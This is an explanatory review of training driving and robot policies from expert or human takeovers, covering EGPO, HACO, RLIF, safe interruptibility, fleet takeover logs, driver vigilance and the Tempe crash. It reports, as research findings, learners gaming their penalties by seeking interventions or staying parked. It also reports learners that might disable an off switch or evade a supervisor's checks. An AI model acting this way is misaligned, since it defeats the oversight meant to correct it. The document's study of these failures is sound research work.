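RLIF is one of several methods that penalise the learner for takeovers. The penalty marks a mistake, and it also discourages the learner from relying on the expert. A learner that trains on rewards can come to depend on the expert, because the expert's good driving raises the learner's score.

### How a learner comes to depend on its guardian

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually favours the actions that lead to the highest total. Suppose a car earns one point per metre of progress. A half-trained learner driving alone crashes after 40 metres and earns 40 points. If it heads for the edge of the road instead, the guardian takes over and drives the remaining 300 metres, bringing the total to over 300. If the training algorithm ignores who was driving, the learner becomes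 more likely to head for the edge.

The learner also never experiences the consequences of this habit, because the guardian keeps the car on the road during training. A penalty for the intervention can stand in for the crash that the guardian prevented.

### EGPO: a limit on the guardian's driving

Peng and colleagues built such a penalty into Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), their 2021 method for training with a guardian. The learner is trained to maximise its reward while keeping the expected number of intervention steps per drive at or below a limit C. In their experiments, they set C to 20 for drives that could last up to 1,500 steps.

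The algorithm turns the limit into a price, known as a Lagrange multiplier and written λ:

objective = reward − λ × (intervention steps − C)

A separate network, the intervention critic, estimates how many intervention steps will follow each action. The penalty therefore also applies to earlier actions that lead to an intervention.

The price has to change as the learner improves. The simplest rule raises λ a little after every round in which interventions exceed the limit. By the time the learner has improved, λ may be far too high, and it then takes many rounds to come down. To reduce these swings, Peng and colleagues used a PID controller, a standard device in control engineering. With their settings,

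λ = 5 × excess + 0.01 × accumulated excess + 0.1 × latest change in excess

where the excess is the average number of intervention steps minus C. Suppose the average has just fallen from 40 to 30 and past excesses add up to 500. Then λ is 50 + 5 − 1 = 54. The first term reacts immediately, the second keeps up the pressure if a small excess persists, and the third eases off when the number is already falling.

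The researchers trained cars on 100 MetaDrive scenes and tested them alone on 50 others. The guardian's expert was a trained policy that succeeded in 86% of tests. They also removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Success in unassisted tests |
|---|---|
| Full EGPO | 0.85 |
| No extra training term favouring the expert's actions | 0.80 |
| No reward for progress or arrival | 0.79 |
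| No PID controller | 0.67 |
| Guardian that intervenes by distance to cars and road edge | 0.57 |
| No limit on interventions | 0.00 |

Without the limit, the guardian intervened extremely often and the learner steered straight for the edge of the road. Tests had no guardian to take over, so the learner ran off the road every time.

The learner performed surprisingly well without a driving reward. The interventions and the expert's actions seem to have provided most of the information it needed.

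A penalty helps only if the learner can lower it. When Peng and colleagues made the guardian very strict, performance fell. At the strictest setting the expert drives all the time, so λ grows large and damages training however well the learner would have driven. Learners also did worse with experts that succeeded in only 60% or 30% of tests, possibly because those experts intervened erratically.

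In a small trial with a human guardian and a single map, the car reached a 90% success rate after 15,000 steps. A reinforcement learning method with a safety constraint but no guardian needed 185,000 steps to reach 94%.

### HACO: charging by disagreement

A year later, in HACO, Li and colleagues replaced the trained expert with a person and dropped the driving reward altogether. Their learner adjusts its policy to maximise

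proxy value + randomness − intervention value

The proxy value represents what the human seems to want. Training raises the value of the human's actions and lowers the value of the actions they overruled. The later PVP does much the same, but with fixed targets of +1 and −1. The randomness term encourages the learner to try different actions within what the human allows.

The intervention value is the expected sum of future takeover costs, with later ones counting slightly less. The cost of one takeover is

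cost = 1 − cosine of the angle between the learner's action and the human's

An action has two components, steering and acceleration, so we can draw it as an arrow. If the learner accelerates and the human brakes, both without steering, the arrows point in opposite directions and the penalty is 2. If the human instead steers without accelerating or braking, the arrows are at right angles and the penalty is 1. If both do the same thing, the penalty is 0.

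HACO applies this penalty only at the first step of a takeover, because the learner's action at that point made the person step in. Grading the penalty also limits the harm from late takeovers, because the penalty is small if the learner is already correcting in the same direction as the human.

But the cosine compares only the directions of the arrows, not their lengths. If a child runs into the road and the learner brakes at a tenth of full strength while the human brakes fully, the penalty is zero, even though the learner would have hit the child. The learner can still learn to brake harder from the proxy value.

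The researchers compared HACO with reinforcement learning methods that had no human supervisor. PPO, like SAC, is a standard algorithm. "Shaped reward" means that collisions reduced the reward, and "constrained" means that the algorithm used a multiplier to limit collisions, as EGPO does to limit interventions. A violation is a collision with a vehicle or obstacle.

| Method | Training steps | Violations in training | Violations per 1,000 steps | Success in unassisted tests |
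|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| SAC, shaped reward | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 2.8 | 0.82 |
| SAC, constrained | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 1.8 | 0.73 |
| PPO, shaped reward | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 24.3 | 0.69 |

HACO had about 90 times fewer violations than the SAC version, with similar test success. Most of that difference comes from HACO's training being 33 times shorter. The SAC version had less than three times as many violations per step as HACO. This suggests that the human helped more by speeding up learning than by preventing collisions at any given moment.

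The trained car still performed well below its human teacher, who succeeded in 98% of drives and averaged 0.16 violations per drive, compared with the car's 0.79. In CARLA, a car trained for ten minutes on camera-like overhead images succeeded in 35% of drives in a new town, the same rate PPO achieved with 500,000 steps.

### At the road edge and in the parking space

Li and colleagues also trained one car without the intervention value and another with a flat penalty of 1 per intervention instead of the cosine. Neither completed any of the tests.

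| Method | Charge for a takeover | Behaviour in unassisted tests | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | none | drove off the road | 0.00 |
| HACO | none | drove towards the road edge | 0.00 |
| HACO | flat cost of 1 | stayed parked at the start | 0.00 |
| HACO | cosine cost | drove | 0.83 |

The learner came to seek interventions when they carried no penalty, and a flat penalty made it avoid them by not driving at all. Li and colleagues attribute this refusal to drive to late takeovers, because a flat penalty punishes a correction as much as a mistake. A stationary car also rarely needs rescuing, so a learner that can't tell good driving from bad can still keep its penalties low by staying where it is.

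*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) reports the same two failures, each with a success rate of 0.02. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both groups ran these comparisons only once and many of their figures are nearly the same, including a success rate of 0.397 in both papers when the human took over rarely. The EGPO and HACO results are better evidence of dependence, because the guardian was a network in EGPO and a person in HACO.

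HAIM-DRL uses HACO's takeover cost, also charged only at the first step, and adds a second cost for disturbing the traffic behind. A simple traffic model predicts how the car's current action will change the average speed of the vehicles following it:

disturbance cost = 1 − e^−(predicted speed − current speed)

The software applies this cost only when the car's acceleration crosses a threshold. Huang and colleagues intend it to discourage sudden braking, among other things. As printed, though, the formula gives a positive cost when the following traffic speeds up and a negative cost, in effect a bonus, when it slows down. In their tests, adding the cost lowered the share of disturbances from 3.5% to 2.3%. The success rate was 0.85, compared with 0.83 for HACO, a difference too small to mean much.

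### RLIF: the takeover as the only reward

HACO still learns from how the person drives during a takeover. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is meant to work even if that driving is poor. The paper's example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision, when the car should have avoided getting into that situation.

RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step. The learner is then trained to keep its total reward as close to zero as possible. PVP leaves its −1 at the takeover itself, but RLIF passes the penalty back to earlier steps that made the takeover hard to avoid. The expert's actions also go into the data, but the learner doesn't have to copy them.

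Luo and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, with experts they had deliberately made weak. A score of 100 matches a good reference policy.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with randomly timed takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |
| Walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Turning a pen in the hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |

RLIF's learners did far better than the experts who corrected them, while HG-DAgger's learners mostly stayed near the expert's level. But the researchers used a separate estimate of how good each action was to decide when the experts should intervene, and this estimate could be much more accurate than the experts' own performance would suggest. Making it less accurate made the learners worse. The experiment therefore models a supervisor who recognises bad driving but can't drive well, rather than one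 who is bad at both.

The theory makes the same distinction. Call the policy behind the intervention decisions the judge. Under the paper's assumptions,

RLIF's shortfall ≤ smaller of (judge's shortfall, expert's shortfall) + δε/(1 − γ)

A shortfall is the gap to the best possible policy. δ is how much worse an action must be before the expert intervenes, ε is a rate of disagreement, and γ is the discount factor. For DAgger, the first term is always the expert's shortfall. If the judge's shortfall is 2 and the expert's is 30, the first term is 2 for RLIF and 30 for DAgger. The proof assumes that the expert's own actions would never trigger an intervention, which is hard to reconcile with a very weak expert and a strict judge.

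RLIF learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with a 100% success rate, using a real robot arm supervised by a person. It also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate in the same kind of setup. None of the tests involved driving. On a road, the learner would have to cause many takeovers before it learned to avoid them, and Luo and colleagues leave the safety of such exploration to future work.

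### Giving the learner something else to aim for

A learner trained only to avoid takeovers may find an easier way to do so than performing the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows this with a simulated lander, which a supervisor stops whenever it descends too fast near the ground. Under RLIF, the lander learned to stay away from the ground altogether, much as the car learned to stay parked under HACO's flat cost.

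They explain the problem by asking which policies would lead to the fewest interventions. Only the best policy avoids them all if the supervisor intervenes at every departure from the best action, but if she intervenes only to prevent one particular mistake, a huge number of policies do, including many that never do the task. Among policies that cause no interventions, RLIF in effect favours the most random behaviour, because it is trained only to avoid interventions.

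Their alternative, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts with a policy that has already learned something about the task, for example through behaviour cloning. It penalises the learner both for interventions and for departing from that policy. If the original policy would move off with probability 0.95 at each step and wait with probability 0.05, the unweighted penalty for always waiting is −log 0.05, or about 3.0 per step, compared with about 0.05 for always moving off. Over 100 steps, the totals are about 300 and 5. A parked car would therefore avoid takeovers but incur a large penalty for not driving. RIFT improved on the original policy across a range of intervention rules, including some that gave RLIF too little information. However, it relies on the original policy to favour the right actions. If that policy waits too long at junctions, the penalty encourages the learner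 to keep doing so.

Another remedy is a separate reward for the task. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), a robot gets 10 points for success and loses 0.05 at every other step, so it loses 10 points if it does nothing for 200 steps. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for robot hands, combines a task reward with a penalty on the last few steps before a takeover. The penalty is largest for the final step because earlier actions are less certain to have caused the problem. Only the first few takeovers in each attempt count, so that many penalties in one bad attempt don't overwhelm the reward for success. For a car, a task reward brings back some of the difficulty HACO tried to avoid. Rewarding arrival is easy, but it's much harder to specify how much a car should give way or how close it may pass a cyclist.

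Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, do the opposite of penalising takeovers and give the learner a bonus for each step under human control. The bonus encourages it to try what the human did, even if the human's correction was imperfect. Used carelessly, this would produce the dependence seen in EGPO, because the bonus would also raise the value of whatever led to the takeover. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two value estimates:

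task value = task reward + γ × task value of the next step

optimistic value = task reward + bonus + γ × task value of the next step

The learner chooses actions by the optimistic value. But both formulas use the task value for the next step, so the bonus at a takeover doesn't spread to earlier steps. In simulated and real robot tasks, success rates were 10–50% higher than with competing methods.

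To study when people intervene, the researchers also had eight participants supervise simulated robot arms. The participants tended to take over when progress stalled, rather than in response to a single bad action. A supervisor who did the same in a car would take over if it stayed parked, so the car could no longer avoid the penalty by parking. Training instructions could explicitly tell supervisors to treat an unnecessary stop as an error.

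### Learning as if nobody would interrupt

Penalties make the learner take interruptions into account, whereas *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) aims to keep interruptions from influencing what it learns. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although the designers still want it to go out. A learner might also try to disable its off switch, or seek interruptions if they increase its reward.

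Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it chooses the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether a temporal-difference learning algorithm has this property can depend on which next action it uses to update its estimates. Suppose a supervisor always stops the car at a certain junction. Sarsa values the approach to the junction by what the car did next, which was to stop, so the learner may start to avoid that route. Q-learning values the approach by the best action available at the junction, even if the supervisor prevented the car from taking it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

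The proof's conditions don't suit driving well. There must be a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, so the proof doesn't cover fatal crashes. The learner must also keep trying every action in every situation, so interruptions can't always work. In one schedule that meets these conditions, the learner ignores the stop button with probability 1/√n on the nth visit to a situation, which is 10% on the hundredth visit and 1% on the ten-thousandth. Engineers could choose a schedule that starts with a much smaller probability, but even that may be unacceptable near a cliff.

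Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any supervisor who changes a learner's actions. They use the example of a car that has a supervisor only in training, and so should not learn to rely on one. A method that simply maximises the reward it observes will adapt to the supervisor. It may favour situations with less oversight, or actions that evade the supervisor's checks. Q-learning and similar methods ignore the supervisor, as do methods that value the next step by the action the learner itself would choose.

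EGPO and HACO both estimate the value of the next step in that last way, yet without a penalty their learners drove off the road. This is most likely because the guarantee holds only if the learner experiences the results of its own actions, and a guardian prevents this when those actions are dangerous. The network therefore has to extrapolate what would have happened at the road edge, and the penalty supplies some of the missing information.

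Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have already written a correct reward, so interruptions add no information about what the car should do. HACO and RLIF have no such reward, so they rely on takeovers to learn what people want. The right approach therefore depends on why the person stepped in. If the car was drifting towards a cyclist, the takeover should count against it. If company rules require a human to drive in tunnels, a penalty will teach the car to avoid tunnels. Supervisors could mark such takeovers so that the software doesn't penalise them. Deleting those stretches from the data would be riskier, since Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes can itself introduce bias.

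### Testing without the guardian

Graded costs and task rewards make both failures less likely, but they don't show whether a particular learner has avoided them. Training results don't show this either. With the guardian in place, EGPO's car succeeded about as often as the expert from the start of training, before the learner could have learned much.

An unassisted test can reveal both failures, but only if it counts arrivals as well as collisions. Judged by violations alone, HACO's parked car was safer than the version that could drive, with 0.42 violations per drive against 0.79. The parked car's violations may have come from other vehicles running into it. In a less extreme case from the EGPO study, a car trained by behaviour cloning had 0.13 collisions per drive against EGPO's 0.56, but it averaged 15 km/h instead of 28 and completed 57% of its drives instead of 85%.

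## Learning from takeovers recorded on the road

The methods described so far need someone whose task is to correct the learner. Cars with assisted driving already have a driver who must watch the road and take over when necessary. If the cars record each takeover, a manufacturer with a large fleet can collect thousands of corrections without paying a supervisor.

These drivers are trying to get home rather than teach the car, though. Some react only after the car has done something wrong, and a learner that copies them learns to react late. Others take over when the car's plan was sound, and a learner that copies them may unlearn a good manoeuvre.

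### Why drivers take over

In 2021, Gershon, Seaman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study of people driving with Super Cruise, Cadillac's hands-free system for motorways. Dalgaard (2021) reported in *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* that the drivers did not behave as researchers would have expected. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues cite the study in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* as evidence that drivers often take over in conditions the system should be able to handle.

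Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023), in *Takeover Context Matters*, examined 214 takeovers from Super Cruise and 525 from Tesla's Autopilot, all recorded on 16 drivers' everyday trips. They grouped the takeovers by how the car moved in the ten seconds afterward.

| After the takeover, the car | Super Cruise | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| carried on with little change | 67% | 62% |
| braked strongly | 24% | 23% |
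| accelerated from a low speed | 6% | 8% |
| swerved at a low speed | 3% | 7% |

Many of these drivers were probably just leaving the motorway. Between 40% and 50% of the takeovers in the two largest groups came within a minute of an exit or a smaller road. With Super Cruise, the exit came an average of 14 seconds after the takeover if the driver braked and 30 seconds after it if the car continued smoothly.

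Yang and colleagues included only takeovers followed by at least ten seconds of manual driving, so their sample leaves out brief corrections. A calm takeover doesn't prove that the system's plan was sound, since the driver may have seen trouble coming and acted early.

In a 2024 field study, Schwager and colleagues asked drivers using a system that controls only the car's speed to note their reason for each intervention. Most often, the drivers wanted a different speed when no other traffic was involved, for example in a curve or near a new speed limit. They also intervened repeatedly at particular places but not at similar ones elsewhere.

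One driver pressed the accelerator four times while the car was slowing for two successive speed limits, and explained afterwards that the car should have braked later and more smoothly. A system trained to copy the recording would have learned to surge four times, which the driver didn't want.

### Moving the correction earlier

In *Improving While Deployed* (2026), Ren, Zeng and colleagues designed a method for training on takeovers that are late or unnecessary. They collected logs from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, each covering the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after a takeover. After they removed faulty recordings, 11,162 takeovers remained, or about 186 hours of driving. About 36% involved navigation, such as a missed turn, 34% involved lane changes and 22% involved obstacles. They cite *Human-guided continual learning for multifaceted improvement of self-driving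 vehicles* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2026) for the idea that such records give a model feedback from its own driving.

Ten times a second, the car's network proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds and follows the one it rates highest. Direct imitation would train it to propose the path that the car really took over those six seconds. Just before a takeover, though, that path begins with the car's mistake and ends with the driver's late correction. Ren and colleagues therefore look for a better target:

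1. They generate candidate paths. Some are the network's own proposals and random variations of them, and five are copies of the recorded path in which the driver's correction starts 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds earlier.
2. They train a second network, the scorer, to rank the candidates.
3. In the six seconds before a takeover, they replace the recorded path with the top candidate if its score is more than 0.1 higher. Everywhere else, the recorded path remains the target.
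4. They retrain the part of the driving network that proposes and selects paths. The scorer is not needed in the car.

To shift a correction, let p(s) be the car's recorded position s seconds from now. For a shift of Δ seconds,

new position after s seconds = p(s + Δ) − p(Δ)

Suppose the driver swerves round a street cleaner four seconds from now. A two-second shift makes the swerve begin in two seconds, and subtracting p(Δ) makes the path start at the car's current position. But the shift also moves the manoeuvre back along the road. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres in two seconds, so a right turn would begin 28 metres before the junction. Some shifted paths did leave the road, which is one reason the method needs other candidates and a scorer.

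### Training the scorer

The scorer learns from two rules. The first is that the candidate closest to the path the car took should get the highest score. This rule has full weight in ordinary driving and after a takeover, but only a tenth of that weight in the six seconds before one. Like EIL, it treats a driver's inaction as approval.

The second rule applies only in those six seconds and pushes the recorded path's score below the scores of the alternatives:

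penalty = log(1 + e^(recorded path's score − average score of the alternatives))

The average gives extra weight to high scores. The penalty is 0.69 if the two values are equal and 0.13 if the recorded path scores 2 points lower. Ren and colleagues don't label the driver's correction as better than the car's plan, because the car never finished that plan, so nobody knows how it would have turned out.

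This also allows for the possibility that a takeover was needless. The candidates include the car's own proposals, so the scorer can choose one of those over the driver's action. However, it has no label for whether a takeover was necessary, so it has to infer that from what good driving looks like in the rest of the data.

Its path choices are far from perfect. On recordings of expert driving without takeovers, the path it chose was on average 1.6 metres from the expert's over six seconds, compared with 0.3 metres for the best available candidate and 5.0 metres for a random choice.

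### Results in reconstructed traffic

Ren and colleagues built 3D test scenes from takeover logs that they had kept out of training. As the tested car moves, the software renders what its cameras and lidar would detect from the new position. A run succeeds if it passes automatic checks, including checks for collisions with vehicles, obstacles and kerbs. The table shows success rates on 587 scenes. In an unprotected left turn, the car crosses oncoming traffic that no signal has stopped.

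| Training | All scenes | Another car cuts in | Unprotected left turn | Passing an obstacle against oncoming traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model, no retraining | 70.87% | 86.94% | 42.55% | 40.82% |
| Direct imitation of the logs | 75.30% | 84.90% | 63.83% | 38.78% |
| Full method | 81.60% | 92.65% | 72.34% | 51.02% |

The deployed model failed in 171 scenes, direct imitation in 145 and the full method in 108. Learning from even imperfect takeovers therefore helped, but correcting them more than doubled the benefit. Direct imitation did slightly worse than the deployed model when another car cut in, perhaps because it copied late reactions, but the difference is only five scenes out of 245.

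Large shifts seem to have mattered most. The success rate was about 75% with only the half-second shift, 76% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, and 81% when the candidates also included shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds. Either many corrections came at least two seconds late, or the scorer worked better with a wider choice of candidates.

Replacing more of the recorded paths did not help. The full method replaced about 34% of the paths in the six seconds before a takeover and succeeded in 81.39% of the 591 scenes used for this comparison. Without the six-second window and the minimum score difference, it replaced 77.87% and succeeded in 79.36% of the scenes. The difference was only 12 scenes, which suggests that the extra replacements are unnecessary but is weaker evidence that they do harm.

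The other vehicles in these scenes followed their recorded paths whatever the tested car did. If the car brakes two seconds earlier than in the log, a van behind it keeps its recorded speed and may run into it, even though a real driver would have slowed down. The test can also miss collisions, because no recorded driver can speed up to close a gap that the car is now aiming for. The test shows that the retrained car avoids more collisions with traffic that doesn't react, but not how it would perform among drivers who do. Navigation was the most common reason for a takeover, but the checks the paper lists would not necessarily catch a missed turn.

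### Takeovers staged in a simulator

Few takeover logs are public, so other researchers stage takeovers in simulators, where they can also decide when the expert steps in. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving program in the CARLA simulator as the expert. The program takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs from the learner's by more than 0.2.

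The learner first imitates the expert's actions. It then trains on preferences, much as in PPL, with the expert's action marked as better than the one the learner was most likely to take. After one round, imitation alone raised the share of successful routes from 25% to 30%, preferences alone to 33%, and both together to 35%. Liu and colleagues explain that imitation makes the right action more likely but does little to make the wrong one less likely. The gains levelled off after the fourth round, which they attribute to limits of the original network, such as its inability to recognise the state of a traffic light.

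Such preferences are reasonable when the expert is a program that steps in according to a fixed rule, but they are riskier with real drivers. When Ren and colleagues trained their scorer on similar pairs, with the recorded takeover marked as better, the success rate was 76.31%, about five points below that of their own method.

*CoReVLA* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used human drivers. Its learner drives in a virtual environment, and whenever it crashes or gets stuck, the software replays the scene for a person in a virtual-reality headset, who can take over. In one scene, a pedestrian steps out from behind roadside bushes. The learner had accelerated, while the human slowed down on reaching the bushes, before anyone was visible. After training on preferences, the learner also slowed down in a similar test scene where a stopped vehicle hid a pedestrian. But a person supervising a replayed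 failure has reason to be alert, so these takeovers probably come earlier than most on a real road.

### Learning from the second before a takeover

A program can also take over late. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes TakeVLA, which builds on the driving network SimLingo. One of its triggers for a takeover is a prediction that the car will collide within one second. By then, the learner should already have been braking, but it has no expert action from before the takeover to copy.

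TakeVLA fills this gap with language. SimLingo produces a short sentence about what the car should do and why, and its driving depends partly on that sentence. For the last second before a takeover, the training data therefore contain a sentence telling the car, for example, to stop now and avoid a collision, but no steering or braking, so the model has to turn the sentence into an action itself.

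In the first round of training, adding these warnings gave the car a larger safety margin, raising the average time-to-collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds. The success rate, or share of routes finished, was almost unchanged, at 68.0% before and 68.4% after.

In a further stage, the learner tries alternatives in a simple two-second simulation of each recorded takeover. It loses points for collisions and for straying from the expert's path. The penalty for straying improved the results slightly, but it could also discourage solutions better than the expert's, such as the detour that Hu and colleagues' robot learned to take.

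The three simulator methods use Bench2Drive, a set of difficult CARLA routes. The driving score combines how much of the route the car completes with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

| Method | Who takes over | Driving score, before and after | Success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TakeAD | program | 61.82 → 71.39 | 25% → 41% |
| CoReVLA | person | 53.26 → 72.18 | 20% → 50% |
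| TakeVLA | program | 84.79 → 89.72 | 65% → 74% |

CoReVLA's gain looks the largest, but it was measured on a smaller set called Dev10, while the other two methods were tested on all 220 routes. The name and the round percentages suggest that Dev10 has ten scenes, in which case the car went from two successes to five. The methods' starting points also differ too much for the table to show which use of takeovers is best.

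### Too little takeover data, and too much

Because takeovers are rare, the amount of data matters as well as its quality. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, had people correct a car in CARLA from a keyboard. They trained a small additional network to predict both the human's action and the probability P that a human would take over. The car then carries out a mixture:

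action = P × predicted human action + (1 − P) × original action

One experiment limited the number of frames of human intervention to test how many the method needed. The table gives the driving scores on three sets of routes.

| Limit on intervention frames | Long routes | Short routes | Very short routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original system) | 27.0 | 50.4 | 52.1 |
| 1,500 | 26.5 | 48.6 | 60.1 |
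| 3,000 | 30.7 | 53.9 | 69.3 |
| No limit | 35.6 | 64.0 | 72.6 |

With 1,500 frames, the car did slightly worse than the original system on two of the three sets. Shi and colleagues suggest that the network had too few examples to estimate P, so it sometimes overrode the original system at the wrong moment. The drops are small (0.5 and 1.8 points) and might not occur with a method that doesn't mix two drivers in this way. Corrections from inexperienced drivers led to scores only 2–3% lower than those from experienced drivers, probably because the car's mistakes were obvious and easy to correct.

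Training on too high a share of takeover data can also hurt performance. Gao and colleagues varied that share from 10% to 100% in TakeVLA's training. Performance was best at 20% and worst at 100%, when the training data no longer included ordinary driving.

Each takeover can also be used to generate more training data. *DTCCL* (2025), a method for self-driving buses, uses software to create varied copies of the scene after every takeover. The copies keep the same route but change how the surrounding traffic moves, and they provide examples of both safe and unsafe driving. On urban bus routes, this improved overall planning performance by 48.6% compared with retraining on the takeovers directly.

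### Takeovers as a matter of taste

These methods all aim for one policy that drives well for everybody. Schwager and colleagues instead used takeovers to adapt a car to its driver. In a motion simulator, 43 regular users of driver assistance drove a winding country road with the speed control system from the earlier field study. Nothing on the route required them to intervene, so any intervention that wasn't accidental reflected the driver's preference.

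After each drive, the software adjusts the speed at the places where the driver used the pedals. It assumes that people react late, so it extends the intervention backwards by half its length, up to the distance driven in three seconds. It also assumes that they react too strongly, so it averages the driver's speed and the system's. If the system drives a stretch at 80 km/h and the driver speeds up to 90, the system will drive it at about 85 next time. If that is still too slow, the driver can press the pedal again.

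Interventions took up 54.68% of driving time with the ordinary system and 22.97% with the adaptive one. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. Everyone drove the ordinary system first, so some of the change may come from practice. The percentages also include all the time a driver had a different cruising speed set, so one press of a lever could count as a long intervention. When the adaptive system reused that setting on the next drive, the time no longer counted.

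Fewer interventions did not necessarily mean safer driving. The ordinary system never exceeded the speed limit, but the adaptive one could in places where its driver had previously pressed the accelerator. It also learned from accidental inputs, which drivers found irritating to undo.

A takeover therefore can't be used to label a mistake until someone has worked out why it happened. Takeover counts, like those companies publish, mix all the reasons together.

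| Why the driver took over | What a learner could take from the record |
|---|---|
| The plan was dangerous | an earlier version of the correction |
| The plan was sound, but the driver did not trust it | the car's own plan |
| The driver prefers another speed | a setting for this driver at this place |
| The driver was leaving the motorway | perhaps nothing about the quality of the driving |

Schwager and colleagues report that neural networks can distinguish necessary interventions from voluntary ones in their field data. They also propose learning only from places where a driver intervenes consistently over several drives. This would filter out interventions made by accident or because of a passing mood, but it would be a poor rule for safety, because a driver may meet a particular danger only once.

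## The safety argument for limiting expert involvement

Engineers who want the expert to do less can argue that this need not make training or testing more dangerous. The argument runs as follows:

1. People who watch for rare failures lose vigilance, so constant supervision protects less than it appears to.
2. Every handover of control carries a risk of its own.
3. Experts make mistakes when they take over.
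4. A gate can find the moments when an expert is needed.
5. Fewer interventions at better moments can therefore be as safe as constant supervision.

The argument needs much more support for robot-gated schemes than for human-gated ones. If the software misses an error, an expert who is still watching may catch it, but nobody will if she has stopped watching.

### How well people watch

*Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviewed 20 papers on drivers who supervise partly automated cars. In general research on vigilance, people's performance drops mainly during the first 15 minutes and then levels off. One analysis of a car on real roads found that the driver had to do something only once every 240 to 400 km, which at 100 km/h means watching for 2.4 to 4 hours between interventions.

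*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) reports an experiment in which participants watched for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. They also found the work demanding and stressful. Researchers at Rice University and Texas Tech University gave 60 drivers a similar 40-minute task, and their accuracy fell by 7% to 21%, Electronics360 reported. *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024) found a smaller decline in people who drove the car themselves, so driving seems to protect somewhat against the loss of vigilance.

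Drivers can watch the road and still fail to prevent a crash. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers used a car that drove very reliably but needed supervision. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object, apparently expecting the car to deal with it.

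Some evidence goes against this argument. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) had people look away from the road for different lengths of time before showing them a scene. How long they looked away made no difference to how often or how quickly they noticed an imminent hazard. But they only had to press a button, which is easier than deciding to overrule a car and then steering it. Cabrall et al. (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance experiments and the tasks used to study vigilance in driving. Only two of the 20 papers in McWilliams and Ward's review used real roads, with 22 and 10 participants, so it is uncertain how much vigilance declines in ordinary traffic.

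Professional test drivers should do better than volunteers in a simulator because they are trained, they know the car is unfinished, and a camera or a colleague can check that they are paying attention. If two people each miss 28% of dangerous errors independently, both miss the same error only about 8% of the time. But they may well miss the same errors if both have learned to expect the car to brake.

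The supervisor's vigilance also depends on how often the car makes mistakes. She is busy when it errs every minute but has almost nothing to do once it errs only once a week. The argument against relying on a supervisor is therefore weak early in training, when the car needs the most help, and becomes stronger as the car improves.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

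| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| about 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show. |
| 5.6 seconds | The car's software detects the pedestrian, who is pushing a bicycle across the road, but classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determines that a collision is imminent. It does not brake hard, because its designers left such emergencies to the operator. |
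| about 1 second | The operator looks up. |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer. |

The car was travelling at 63 km/h when it hit the pedestrian. The software had classified her as an unknown object and as a cyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly.

The operator had completed this route 73 times in automated mode since her training. She spent nearly a third of the final trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors.

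The crash is strong evidence that a trained operator can stop supervising the car, but it doesn't show that Uber needed less supervision. About five months earlier, the company had gone from two people in each car to one, partly because a new tablet made it easier to record events. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB concluded that removing the second person had increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a layer of protection.

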